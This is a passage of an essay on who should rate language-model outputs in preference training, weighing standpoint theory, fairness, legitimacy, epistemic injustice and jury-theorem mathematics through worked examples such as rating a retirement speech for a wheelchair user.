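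Biological theory was changing too. Wilson (2002), in *I, Primate*, a review of two books on primatology and motherhood, recounts how biologists in the 1960s stopped explaining behaviour by its benefit to the group and began to treat each animal as pursuing its own reproductive strategy. This gave biologists an obvious reason to study females' strategies, whatever their own social position. It can't be the whole explanation, because biologists of the same school continued to see females as passive, as Bateman had, through the 1970s. Fieldwork also improved. Biologists long thought tamarins were monogamous, until Anne Wilson Goldizen ran the first long-term study of individually marked tamarins in the wild and found females mating with several males.

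González Barman and colleagues cite Haraway's *Primatology is Politics by Other Means* (1984) for the case. It stresses the stories that primatologists tell and the social power they need to tell them to particular audiences. This suggests that women may also have mattered partly because they gained enough standing to make colleagues attend to evidence already in print. Carole Jahme's book *Beauty and the Beasts* offers a less promising explanation. According to Times Higher Education's *A good look at primates, or just good-looking?* (2000), the book credits women with more patience and greater sympathy for the animals. That makes the advantage a feminine trait, which is what standpoint theorists deny.

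The case can't separate these causes, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed with the new theory but without women. Still, the case makes it hard to believe that the field's composition was irrelevant. It is weaker support for recruiting raters, since the women had scientific training, published their arguments and could answer critics.

Wylie describes a case that comes closer to testing the effect of group membership alone. Women did most of the work that brought questions about gender into archaeology, but nearly half of the people at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. The women belonged to the first cohorts of archaeologists that were more than 20% female. Wylie thinks their presence conflicted with the field's assumptions about gender, which led some people, mostly women, to notice those assumptions.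 If she is right, social location can sometimes help people notice such assumptions even if they never develop a standpoint. This is probably the best argument in this literature for recruiting by demographic group.

### Rating a speech about a disabled colleague

Suppose raters have to pick the better of two short retirement speeches that a model wrote for Priya, who uses a wheelchair and has run the payroll for thirty years. Answer A says that she never let her wheelchair hold her back and inspired everyone just by coming in each morning. Answer B thanks her for moving the company to a new payroll system without anybody missing a payday.

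Many would find A the warmer of the two. A rater who uses a wheelchair may have heard the same compliment from strangers while buying groceries. She may notice that A presents turning up for work as an achievement, which implies that the speaker expected very little of Priya. Disability activists call this sort of praise "inspiration porn", a phrase that the Australian comedian and activist Stella Young made popular. The phrase is an example of what the theory calls an achieved resource, because people compared their experiences, saw a pattern and named it. Priya's brother may know the idea better than someone who began using a wheelchair last month.

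Now suppose 100 people compare the speeches. Ten are disabled, and all ten prefer B. Of the other 90, 60 prefer A and 30 prefer B. The totals are 60 for A and 40 for B, the same split as in the car-free streets example. Again, nothing in the record shows that ten of the votes for B are based on knowledge that the other raters mostly lack.

The click would lose most of that knowledge even if B won. It wouldn't identify the sentence at fault, so a model trained on many such choices might learn to leave wheelchairs out of speeches, including speeches where the person would want her wheelchair mentioned. A tick-box for "demeaning" would help identify the problem, and a short written reason, as Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest, would explain it much better. The format can also prevent people from giving feedback at all. *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a conceptual analysis of RLHF, warns that restrictive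 ways of giving feedback may shut out neurodivergent people.

### Situated values

Donna Haraway's essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988) is the best-known statement of the claim that knowledge is situated. She attacks the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. Hester explains in *Against Immediacy* (2024) that Haraway wants feminists to avoid both relativism and any single, total vision. Haraway considers relativism another form of the god trick, because someone who calls all views equally good also claims to stand nowhere. She prefers partial knowledge from people who say where they stand and can answer for it. She also warns against romanticising the view from below, and Hester similarly holds that lived experience has its limits.

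A reward model's score is a fairly clear example of what Haraway objects to, because it doesn't record who made the judgments or from what social position. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) builds a detailed criticism of RLHF on her work and Harding's, and extends their ideas about knowledge to values. Two people can both value fairness while one means helping the worst-off and the other means treating like cases alike. People also differ over how to act on a value and how to rank it against others. All of this can change with the situation, which in the paper includes the user, the AI system, the context and the time.

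Part of Arzberger and colleagues' criticism is that developers collect ratings at design time, without access to the people who will use the model or their situations. Raters are demographically unlike users, and the usual task reduces their judgment to one measure of "goodness", without their reasons or circumstances. Like Coyne, Arzberger and colleagues object to checking raters against preset answers on questions where values differ. In their hypothetical example, a rater under acute stress asks a model for help and prefers a sympathetic reply to a practical one. Because the rating doesn't include her state of mind, the model learns to prefer sympathy in general, even for people who want practical advice.

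The rest of their criticism concerns the model in use. Values change and new situations come up, but a trained model mostly can't tell which values matter to the person using it. If training never revisits which values matter, the model keeps those of an earlier time.

Arzberger and colleagues propose collecting values, reasons and situations along with judgments, first from raters and later from users. They would encode these in several transparent reward functions. The model would adapt as it is used, either to each user or towards principles that people with different values can all accept. They recognise that adapting to each user can trap people in their existing opinions, and that seeking agreement can push minorities aside.

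Their example is a stronger argument for asking about circumstances than for diversifying the pool of raters. Stress isn't a demographic category, so even a perfectly representative panel would produce the same misleading record. They also say that a situation involves a nearly infinite number of factors, and no pool could sample them all. They say little about which raters know more than others. If people's values simply differ, that may be a reason to consult everyone affected, but it doesn't make anyone's judgment more credible.

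Dal Molin and Rowe, in *Fine-Tuning as Repair?* (2026), tried to put situated knowledge into practice on a small scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset they curated with 65 participants, and 19 other people then evaluated the result for gender bias. They present this as a proof of concept, and it can't show that the participants' social positions caused any difference in bias.

### If every view is partial, why prefer any?

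The claims about situated knowledge and advantage seem to conflict. If nobody judges from a neutral position, it is unclear by what standard a disabled rater's view of Priya's speech could be better than anyone else's. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. Susan Hekman raised a version of it in 1997, objecting that standpoint theorists promise a more objective account of society that starts from the lives of oppressed women but never argue that they can provide one.

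Wylie replies that comparing two partial views doesn't require an impartial one. She treats objectivity as a family of virtues that a claim can have, such as fitting detailed local evidence, holding across many cases, cohering with other knowledge, and explaining things. No claim can have all of these fully, and which ones matter depends on the problem, but one claim can still do better than another on a given problem. Although Blanche is not neutral, her account of the murder is better than the family's because it fits more of the evidence.

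This works well when raters disagree about something they could check. If most raters expect Priya to enjoy speech A and the disabled raters expect her to wince, a developer can ask people in Priya's position. That helps less if everyone agrees on how she would react but disagrees about whether praise she enjoys can still demean her. Siding with the disabled raters would then require an ethical reason, perhaps that people should have some say in how others describe them.

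It also means the advantage has to be demonstrated case by case. Wylie accepts this. She thinks people can't settle in the abstract which standpoints make a difference, and should investigate the question with the best research tools available.

### Differences within groups

Another worry is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share a nature that gives them a common outlook. Harding herself raised it in 1986 against psychoanalytic versions of standpoint theory. Wylie reports that Harding noticed how closely the supposedly feminine way of knowing resembled the one that advocates of a pan-African world view claimed for African men and women alike. Later versions of the theory rest instead on shared social conditions, which have historical causes and can change.

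That answers the objection to the theory, but recruiters can reintroduce essentialism through the categories on a recruitment form. A box marked "disabled" covers a deaf programmer, a retired miner with damaged lungs and Priya, but only Priya has much experience of what people say to wheelchair users.

People who share an experience still disagree about it. Many autistic people prefer to be called "autistic people", while some prefer "people with autism". Women who studied primates disagreed too. Wilson notes that many other primatologists and feminists regarded Hrdy's sociobiological approach with suspicion. Standpoint theorists can reply that they never predicted unanimity, since a standpoint develops through argument within a group. This seems right, but it doesn't tell a developer which side to follow. A developer who trains a separate reward model on disabled raters and follows their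 majority verdict still overrules the disabled raters who disagree with it.

The advantage also has limits, even for someone who clearly has it. Wylie, drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, points out that oppression often includes being denied education and information. Workers in a Mexican border factory may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them without knowing why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Priya may be the best judge of the speech but no better than anyone else at judging an answer about how a government calculates disability benefits.

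### Quotas and over-representation

A demographic quota is therefore at best a proxy for what standpoint theory values. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of disabled raters and 15% of other raters would spot the problem with speech A. A pool of 100 raters, ten of them disabled, would then contain on average about 20 people who would spot it, most of them not disabled. Doubling the number of disabled raters in a pool of the same size would raise the total only to 24. Surveys are needed to find out how well demographic traits actually predict ratings. InstructGPT's pool shows how loose the connection between demographics and judgment can be. In the survey that González Barman and colleagues reproduce, 22% of its raters were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, but the researchers had selected raters partly for agreeing with them.

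Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that treating demographic traits as standpoints also gives developers false confidence that they have included the right people. They recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have the relevant standpoint. This should produce better-informed raters, though people who join advocacy groups may well think differently from people who don't. Outsiders can at least check a demographic quota, but nobody can audit a developer's claim to have hired people with the right critical consciousness, and a developer could use that claim to justify hiring people it already agrees with.

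A developer that recruits raters by group has to decide how many to take from each. Proportional representation suits a developer that wants to know what the public thinks. González Barman and colleagues consider over-representing marginalised groups because they ask whether representation should be the main goal or only a means to epistemic and ethical ends.

Slight over-representation has very little effect when a single reward model is trained on everybody's choices. In the example where all the disabled raters prefer B, raising their share of the pool from 10% to 15% lowers the vote for A from 60% to about 57%. B would win only if they made up more than 25% of the pool. So if a developer ran the experiment that González Barman and colleagues suggest and the model's answers barely changed, this wouldn't show that the added raters had nothing to contribute.

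Over-representation helps much more with noticing problems. If five raters see each answer and a group makes up 2% of the pool, the chance that at least one of its members sees a given answer is about 10%. If the group makes up 10% of the pool, the chance is about 41%. This helps only if the developer investigates when one rater out of five objects, rather than letting the other four outvote her.

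Oversampling a small group also gives a more precise estimate of its views. In a proportional pool of 1,000 raters, a group that makes up 2% of the population has 20 members. If they split about evenly on a question, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points. With 200 members, it falls to about 3.5. The developer can then weight the group back down to 2% when estimating the views of the whole population, as pollsters do.

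Since the advantage is limited to certain topics, a developer might instead send prompts about disability to disabled raters and leave the general pool unchanged. This is cheaper and avoids giving anyone extra influence over unrelated questions, such as those about prime numbers. But it works only for prompts that someone has already recognised as being about disability. A request to plan an office party wouldn't look like one, and most raters could easily approve a plan that put the party up a flight of stairs.

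## Moral and political argument: fairness and legitimacy

Even if the disabled raters who disliked the speech about Priya knew nothing that the other raters didn't, it might be wrong for 60 strangers to decide how a model talks about her. Ethical arguments for rater pluralism start from the possibility that developers owe people something even when including them doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

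González Barman and colleagues mostly treat the ethical case as one argument, about inclusion and bias, but it is easier to assess as three separate complaints. A developer might ignore people's claims on how a model treats them, settle public controversies without the right to, or treat some people as less worth listening to. Hiring varied raters remedies some of these problems better than others.

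### Claims on how a model behaves

It isn't obvious that the public has any claim on a company's product. Readers, for example, have no right to be consulted about the tone of a novel. Coyne accepts that the same is true of a model's style, because the company has property rights and a reputation at stake in how its model talks. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, however, the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel argues that AI systems that become part of a society's basic institutions need a public justification, must support citizens' rights and must have fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. On this view, the public has a much stronger claim on a model that schools and benefit offices rely on than on a hobbyist's chatbot.

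In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. The leading Western theories either have implications that seem badly wrong or leave too much open. Even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't persuade everybody else by evidence and reason, since reasonable people hold different views about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls called this disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

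Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles when people continue to disagree. A developer could look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". It could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, or combine people's actual views by some fair rule. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the idea that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes. They object that "helpful, honest and harmless" gives a model too little guidance when it serves many parties in many settings, and doesn't justify the model's behaviour to the people affected by it.

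The veil of ignorance gives only limited support to rater pluralism, because a philosopher can reason about it alone. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe AI, and more tentatively suggests they would want human control and some priority for the least well off. A developer could adopt all of these principles without changing its pool of raters.

A varied pool of raters can also produce unfair results, for some of the reasons Gabriel gives against relying on preferences. People have preferences about how others live, so a rater who disapproves of same-sex marriage may mark down a good answer to two women planning their wedding. People also adapt to deprivation and come to expect less than they deserve, so someone who has only had curt replies from a benefits office may give a curt answer top marks.

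Fairness can also require giving some people's claims more weight than others'. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on this approach to alignment, draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a model helps plan an office party for 100 staff. Ninety would rather it didn't ask about step-free access, but the ten who can't climb stairs want it to ask. The 90 would lose a few seconds each if it asked, while the ten could miss the party if it didn't. The ten have the stronger claim, so the model should ask, even though the majority would vote against it.

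When people have equal claims but only one can get what they want, Broome favours a lottery, which gives each of them a chance. Developers of language models need lotteries less often than lawmakers do, because a model can answer one user formally and another informally. Claims conflict mainly when an answer to one person affects somebody else, as the speech affects Priya, or when many people depend on the same information. In those cases developers have to find out whom the answer affects and how badly. Raters from the affected group can help, but so can interviews and a working complaints procedure.

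### Where raters would get the right to decide

A decision procedure is legitimate if it gives people reason to accept its results even when they disagree with them. A city council, for example, can decide whether to close streets to cars without proving that closing them is best. Concern about who decides such matters for AI extends beyond philosophers. In *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, Umbrello (2026) cites Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, which holds that a more moral AI isn't enough if a few people determine its morality. Umbrello reads this as a structural claim that would hold even if alignment techniques worked.

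Coyne sets two conditions for raters' authority, that they are selected to be representative and that the developer consents to be bound. One objection is that the developer sets up the whole process and the raters answer to the developer. Coyne replies that organisations often create roles with authority over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. The developer would choose the values and the method of combining votes, and then not interfere.

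That is possible in principle, but ordinary rating work falls far short of it. People apply because they want that job at that wage, and the company keeps the workers it likes. To meet the condition of representative selection, a developer would need to draw names by lot from the population and make it practical for those people to serve, roughly as courts do with jurors.

Working under instructions doesn't by itself disqualify raters, since jurors do it too. But jurors are instructed by a judge, on law that the company on trial didn't write, and they don't depend on the judge for future work. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite research on rating work showing that heavy workloads and strict quality checks lead raters to put what they take to be the client's norms ahead of their own views. A pool of raters under these pressures could match the census exactly and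 still reproduce the company's opinions.

The developer's consent also means less than it seems to. Coyne observes that it is seldom explicit. Even a promise to be bound by the ratings doesn't settle how the model will behave, because the developer still controls the rest of training. The weight of the drift penalty alone can determine whether a 60–40 vote stays 60–40 in the model's answers or becomes nearly unanimous. To make a serious commitment, the developer would have to specify what the model will do after a given vote.

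Coyne's conditions might explain why a developer should obey its raters, but people who use the model also need a reason to accept the result. A random sample of Canadians can't give someone in Nairobi that reason. A panel representing the whole world is hardly feasible, so raters' authority looks more plausible on narrower matters, such as how a model handles one country's elections.

Coyne draws support from philosophers who would choose legislators by lot. Alexander Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) proposes single-issue legislatures, each made up of 300 randomly chosen people. Members would serve for three years, hear from experts and consult the public before deciding. Guerrero argues that powerful interests can capture elected politicians because voters know too little to hold those politicians to account. Little of this applies to a rater who works alone comparing two answers,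 hears no evidence and needs the next batch of work, but much more of it applies to a paid panel that meets for months and writes the raters' instructions.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) raises a difficulty even for the panel. Tossing a coin also treats everybody fairly, so fairness can't be the only reason to obey a democratic decision. Estlund thinks part of the reason is that democratic procedures tend to do better than chance. If he is right, the argument from legitimacy depends partly on the epistemic one. The panel doesn't have to be right on any particular question, but people need some reason to think it does better than chance.

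People who lose a vote must also have reason to accept the result. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when the losers have chances to win on other questions. If every question splits 60–40 and different people make up the 40% each time, the average person is on the winning side 60% of the time, but if the same 40% lose every time, they never win. A representative pool does not prevent this, and it causes a minority group that votes together to lose routinely.

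Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that when a randomly selected panel makes decisions, other citizens must defer blindly to people they neither elected nor can remove. A panel can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and hearing challenges, or by advising a body that voters can hold to account.

There is some evidence on whether the public accepts panels chosen by lot, though for government rather than AI. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries. Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of elites. It also depended partly on whether people expected the assembly to reach the outcome they wanted. This is a problem for anyone who hopes such panels will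 reconcile people to decisions they oppose, although people can have good reasons to accept a decision and still resent it.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that none of crowdsourcing, RLHF or constitutional AI (in which a model judges answers by written principles) can justify a model's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree morally. They point out that unelected people such as public health officials and car designers make controversial decisions all the time. Others can typically accept these decisions because elected bodies indirectly oversee the people who make them, and because those people can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov want the same accountability for AI, which they see as a more promising source of legitimacy than involving more people in training.

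This seems a better model for most of what a company decides, and it doesn't require anyone to treat contractors as if they were elected representatives. It depends on regulators who are willing and able to act. A varied panel would fit this model quite well, as one of the places where a company has to give its reasons.

### Injustice to people as knowers

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer's prejudice leads her to believe a speaker less than he deserves, as when police officers doubt a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what has happened to them. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

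*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends this to models that produce text and images. It describes "generative amplified testimonial injustice", an account that González Barman and colleagues quote. Models are more likely to reproduce the voices that are common and culturally dominant online, and the voices of marginalised people disappear, which makes the dominant accounts more common still. As an invented example, suppose a community's own version of its history appears in 10% of the texts about that history, and a model always gives the most common version instead. If the model then produces half of all new texts on the subject, the community's version falls to 5% of them, and developers train the next model on those texts.

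Calling this an injustice requires an argument, because the model has no prejudice and a view may be rare for good reason. Few texts say that the Earth is flat, for example, and that doesn't wrong flat-earthers. This is an injustice only if the missing voices deserved more credibility than they got, which people have to show case by case, as with the claims of standpoint theory. When they can show it, the charge of injustice adds to the epistemic argument, because the community has a complaint even if no reader ever acts on the one-sided history.

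Developers can also commit this kind of injustice against their own raters. If a developer checks a rater's answer against a preset answer that is wrong, the developer will trust her less when she answers correctly. If the mistake comes from a prejudice about her group, this is very close to what Fricker described. Recruiting more people like her won't help while the check stays, since they will fail it too.

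González Barman and colleagues ask whether a community's underrepresentation in the training texts justifies something like affirmative action in choosing raters. It may, but raters who only choose between answers can't add history that both answers leave out. Adding the community's own writing to the training texts, or paying its members to write answers, addresses the gap more directly.

### Participation without power

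Peter and Devlin argue that broader participation can fail to shift power. They use the term "participation-washing", from Sloane and colleagues, for a show of inclusion that hides cheap labour and gives communities no real influence. They reviewed several efforts to collect more inclusive training data and found that all were consultations, in which participants gave opinions but had no say over the final model. In one, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its models should follow. Peter and Devlin report that the company adopted only one of the principles the public voted for, though it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own.

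Peter and Devlin also cite a worry that consultation gives companies some political legitimacy for decisions the companies still make themselves. A developer can fairly reply that consultation still has value, and Peter and Devlin agree that these projects have taught researchers a lot about how preferences conflict. A company doesn't wrong anyone merely by running an opinion poll, but it does something wrong when it describes the poll as handing over control. A reasonable way to check whether a company has handed over control is to ask which decisions the participants could have stopped.

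Broader participation also requires more rating work, which developers often outsource to people with poor pay and working conditions. *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), a short workshop paper, cites a *Time* report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour evaluating content for large AI systems, including violent and otherwise disturbing material.

Minority raters can expect a larger share of the unpleasant work if developers value them for spotting abuse of their own group. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 20 members of a small minority, and 10,000 prompts need five ratings each. If the work is spread evenly, each person does 50 ratings. If 1,000 of the prompts concern the minority and the developer sends these only to its members, each of them does 250 ratings, all about their own group, while everyone else does about 46. The developer can pay more for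 this work, cap it and let people refuse it, but then it will collect fewer ratings from the people who know most about these prompts.

Zhang and Lu would give more say to people who bear the risks of AI, including content moderators, than to people who represent a demographic category. By that standard, raters have their own claim to a say in how the pipeline works, whichever population they represent.

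### Norms for a role

The arguments above assume that developers should collect preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, because they don't capture the values behind them and theories of rational choice don't establish which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

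Many pupils using an AI tutor would rather have the answer to a homework problem than a hint, and a model tuned on their ratings would learn to give them the answer. Pupils, parents and teachers could still agree that a tutor's job is to give the hint. They could agree on this without sharing a view of the good life, just as patients can agree on what a doctor should keep confidential without sharing a religion.

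The proposal moves pluralism to an earlier stage, where a varied group of people would negotiate the standards that raters then apply. A rater's own preference for the answer over the hint would then be a mistake. The proposal suits González Barman and colleagues' varied panel much better than it suits their partisan raters.

It has two weak points. First, doctors had centuries to work out what they owe patients, and nobody has comparable experience with a machine that acts as tutor, secretary and confidant to millions of people. Second, people can agree on the wording of a standard without agreeing on much else. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles meant and how to apply them. The largest share of the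 documents came from companies and private industry, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Even if a standard requires answers to be "respectful", somebody has to judge which answers are, so the choice of raters still matters.

### Which values to leave out

Even a pluralist developer will want to exclude some values, and González Barman and colleagues distinguish two cases. A malicious rater might reward clearly unethical answers to damage the model, and the remedy is screening and monitoring. A sincere rater might favour sexist answers because of her religious outlook, and the developer then has to decide whether a pool meant to include many outlooks should include hers.

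A few such raters can change the result. Suppose five raters out of 100 choose answer A because it belittles immigrants, and the other 95 split 49 to 46 against it. A wins by 51 to 49.

González Barman and colleagues consider extending Douglas's exception for extreme positions to the selection of raters. But leaving out extremes moves the centre. If views were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the centre would be 5, and excluding everything above 8 would move it to 4. Whoever sets the limits therefore partly decides what counts as balanced.

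The usual reason for giving everyone a say, that people are free and equal, also supports excluding racist preferences. A rater who wants a model to treat Black job applicants as less capable is using her equal say to deny other people's equal standing, so she cannot reasonably appeal to equality when the developer ignores that preference. This reasoning doesn't cover views that are merely unpopular or old-fashioned. Someone can oppose assisted dying or want less immigration without denying that anyone is an equal.

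González Barman and colleagues defend their proposed starting point, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as a minimum consensus that many countries accept, at least in law. They concede that people dispute its interpretation, but say they know of nothing less controversial. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Gabriel adds that people have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, as one would expect of an overlapping consensus.

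Gabriel also sees difficulties with relying on human rights. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give no guidance on many questions. Including rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but these rights have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone would still have to work out what they require of a chatbot.

The Declaration can exclude the worst sexist answers, but it leaves most everyday disputes about sexism to the raters. It easily rules out an answer that advises an employer to reject all women, because it bans discrimination by sex and includes a right to work. An answer that tells a couple that the husband should have the final say is harder to judge, because the Declaration gives spouses equal rights but also protects religion and the expression of opinions. It probably protects a believer's right to hold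 and voice this view, but not a right to a model that recommends it. A joke about women drivers doesn't clearly violate any article, though many people would call it sexist.

What the developer excludes also matters. Dismissing raters with sexist views would lose their judgments on everything else, such as whether an explanation of a tax form is clear, and could remove much of a religious group from the pool. Discarding only their sexist ratings requires knowing their motives, which a click doesn't record. A rule about the model's answers avoids both problems. It can forbid the model to endorse claims of racial inferiority, whatever the raters prefer, and still let it explain what segregationists believed.

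Somebody has to write that rule, and no candidate looks neutral. If the company writes it alone, it imposes its values on everybody else. National law isn't enough because, as Gabriel points out, oppressive practices can have wide support within a society. González Barman and colleagues accept that a truly varied panel might include people with racist or sexist values. Those people would then help write the rule, unless someone screened the panel first and so decided in advance which values to exclude. Rawls's theory has a similar problem, since it requires respect for *reasonable* disagreement and people disagree about who is reasonable.

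A developer can at least make the boundary less arbitrary. It could start with a short public list of forbidden kinds of answer, tie each one to an article of the Declaration, and let people appeal to a body outside the company. Anyone who wanted to exclude a view would then have to justify doing so, which seems right.

### Many local models

People who can't agree on one model could have several. Peter and Devlin discuss a proposal by Varshney to let communities make small modules that adjust a shared model to their own values. The technique, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8, written as the product of two thin tables, needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. That makes training and storage much cheaper, though a community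 still needs data, time and some expertise.

Peter and Devlin would let communities train and own the modules that portray them as characters in video games. A community could license its module to a game studio and withdraw it if the story became insulting, a right that raters normally lack. Members who disliked the portrayal could split off and train another module, as in Peter and Devlin's example of "bankers for Bitcoin".

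For software that advises voters, however, Peter and Devlin would prefer a single system under democratic oversight, which presents a range of views and which parties and citizens help to design. If every party supplied its own model, supporters would mostly hear their own side.

González Barman and colleagues expect specialised models to multiply but think that a few models will remain the default for much of the world, because people tend to settle on the tool that others already use. They add that the people a local model serves also disagree among themselves. A model for Catholics or for Kenyans needs a way to treat dissenters within those groups fairly. Local models could also reinforce stereotypes about the groups they serve.

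Local models work best when an answer matters only to the person who asked for it. They help third parties much less. For example, Priya would still have to sit through speech A if her manager picked a model whose community finds it charming.

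## Mathematical models and group experiments: when varied judges are more accurate

If Estlund is right about authority, a panel chosen by lot needs to judge better than chance. For the epistemic argument for rater pluralism to work, varied raters must also judge better than similar ones. González Barman and colleagues support this claim in a footnote with a theorem known as "diversity trumps ability", though they also cite two of its critics. The theorem has little bearing on raters. An eighteenth-century result about juries is much more relevant, because it describes people who vote without talking to each other.

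### Juries and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Each member of a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct, and the group adopts the majority's choice. The theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: each member is right with the same probability, which is above one half.
- Independence: one member's mistake doesn't make another member's mistake any more likely.

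If both conditions hold, the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose each member is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 members, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

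The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single member when members do worse than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses this point in objecting to writers who use such theorems to argue for including everybody.

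The most important condition for pluralism is that raters' errors are independent. Suppose 300 raters are each right 60% of the time on average but share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers. The bias affects 30% of questions, and each rater is right 30% of the time on those and about 73% of the time on the rest. The majority then gets nearly all of the unaffected questions right and nearly all of the affected ones wrong, so it is right on about 70% of questions overall. The first 25 raters provide almost all of the benefit, and adding another 3,000 similar raters to the 300 would make almost no difference.

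If the 300 raters instead form three equal groups whose biases affect different questions, then whenever one group is wrong, the other two outvote it. On a typical affected question, about 176 of the 300 raters choose the correct answer. The majority is right on more than 99% of all questions, even though no individual rater is more accurate than before.

That is the best case, and it is rather artificial, because the three biases never affect the same question. If each bias affects 30% of questions independently of the others, two or more groups will be wrong together on about 22% of questions, and the majority will be right on about 79%. If all three groups share the bias, the majority's accuracy falls back to 70%, however different the groups are in other respects. Drawing judges from 50 countries does not improve accuracy on questions where people in all 50 prefer the confident answer.

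A small group of differently biased raters doesn't help either. In this example, people without the shared bias would have to make up about 47% of the pool before the majority got the affected questions right, so slightly over-representing them would rarely change the verdict.

Variety among raters is still useful if the developer looks at who agreed. In the example, when three raters agree, they are right about 70% of the time if they come from the same group and about 79% of the time if they come from three groups with different biases. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise argue that agreement among people who reached a conclusion in different ways can confirm it more strongly than agreement among people who reasoned alike. A developer can weigh agreement this way only if the preference data includes each rater's group.

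### Averages and Page's identity

Raters sometimes give scores or estimates instead of choosing between answers. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that applies to averages of such numbers. Write s₁, …, sₙ for the estimates, c for their average and θ for the true value. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Page calls this variance "diversity."

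Suppose three raters estimate how many shops closed after a city made some streets car-free, and the true number is 5. They guess 2, 6 and 10. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average about 11.7. The average guess is 6, and the variance around it is about 10.7. The crowd's squared error is the average squared error minus this variance, which is 1, much lower than the average rater's.

The identity is true of any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that a developer can improve accuracy by adding variety. If the third rater guesses 22 instead of 10, the variance rises to about 74.7, seven times what it was. The average individual error rises even more, to about 99.7, and the crowd's squared error goes from 1 to 25. Variety helps if the individual errors don't grow along with it. Romaniega makes a similar criticism, arguing that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity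 and that Page overlooked this when using it to advocate diversity.

A developer wants raters whose errors point in different directions. If raters' errors have the same variance, average out to zero over many questions, and have a pairwise correlation of ρ, then averaging n raters is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging either 300 or 3,000 raters is about as accurate as averaging five independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make averaging 300 raters as accurate as averaging almost ten independent ones.

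This is probably the best mathematical argument for a varied pool, and it doesn't require raters to interact. The developer can also measure whether people from different groups make less correlated errors, which demographic variety alone doesn't show.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

The slogan "diversity trumps ability" comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants to hire a team of 20. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or choose 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page describe conditions under which the random team does better, because the top scorers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points.

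Their main evidence is a computer simulation. The possible solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver has a list of three step lengths, such as (1, 4, 11). It tries each length in turn, moves ahead by that many points if the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement. The next member of the team starts from that point, and they continue taking turns until none of them can improve the solution.

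With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individuals had an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random individuals had 94.53. Increasing the longest step to 20 widened the gap, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08. But the random members were also competent, since in one representative run the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

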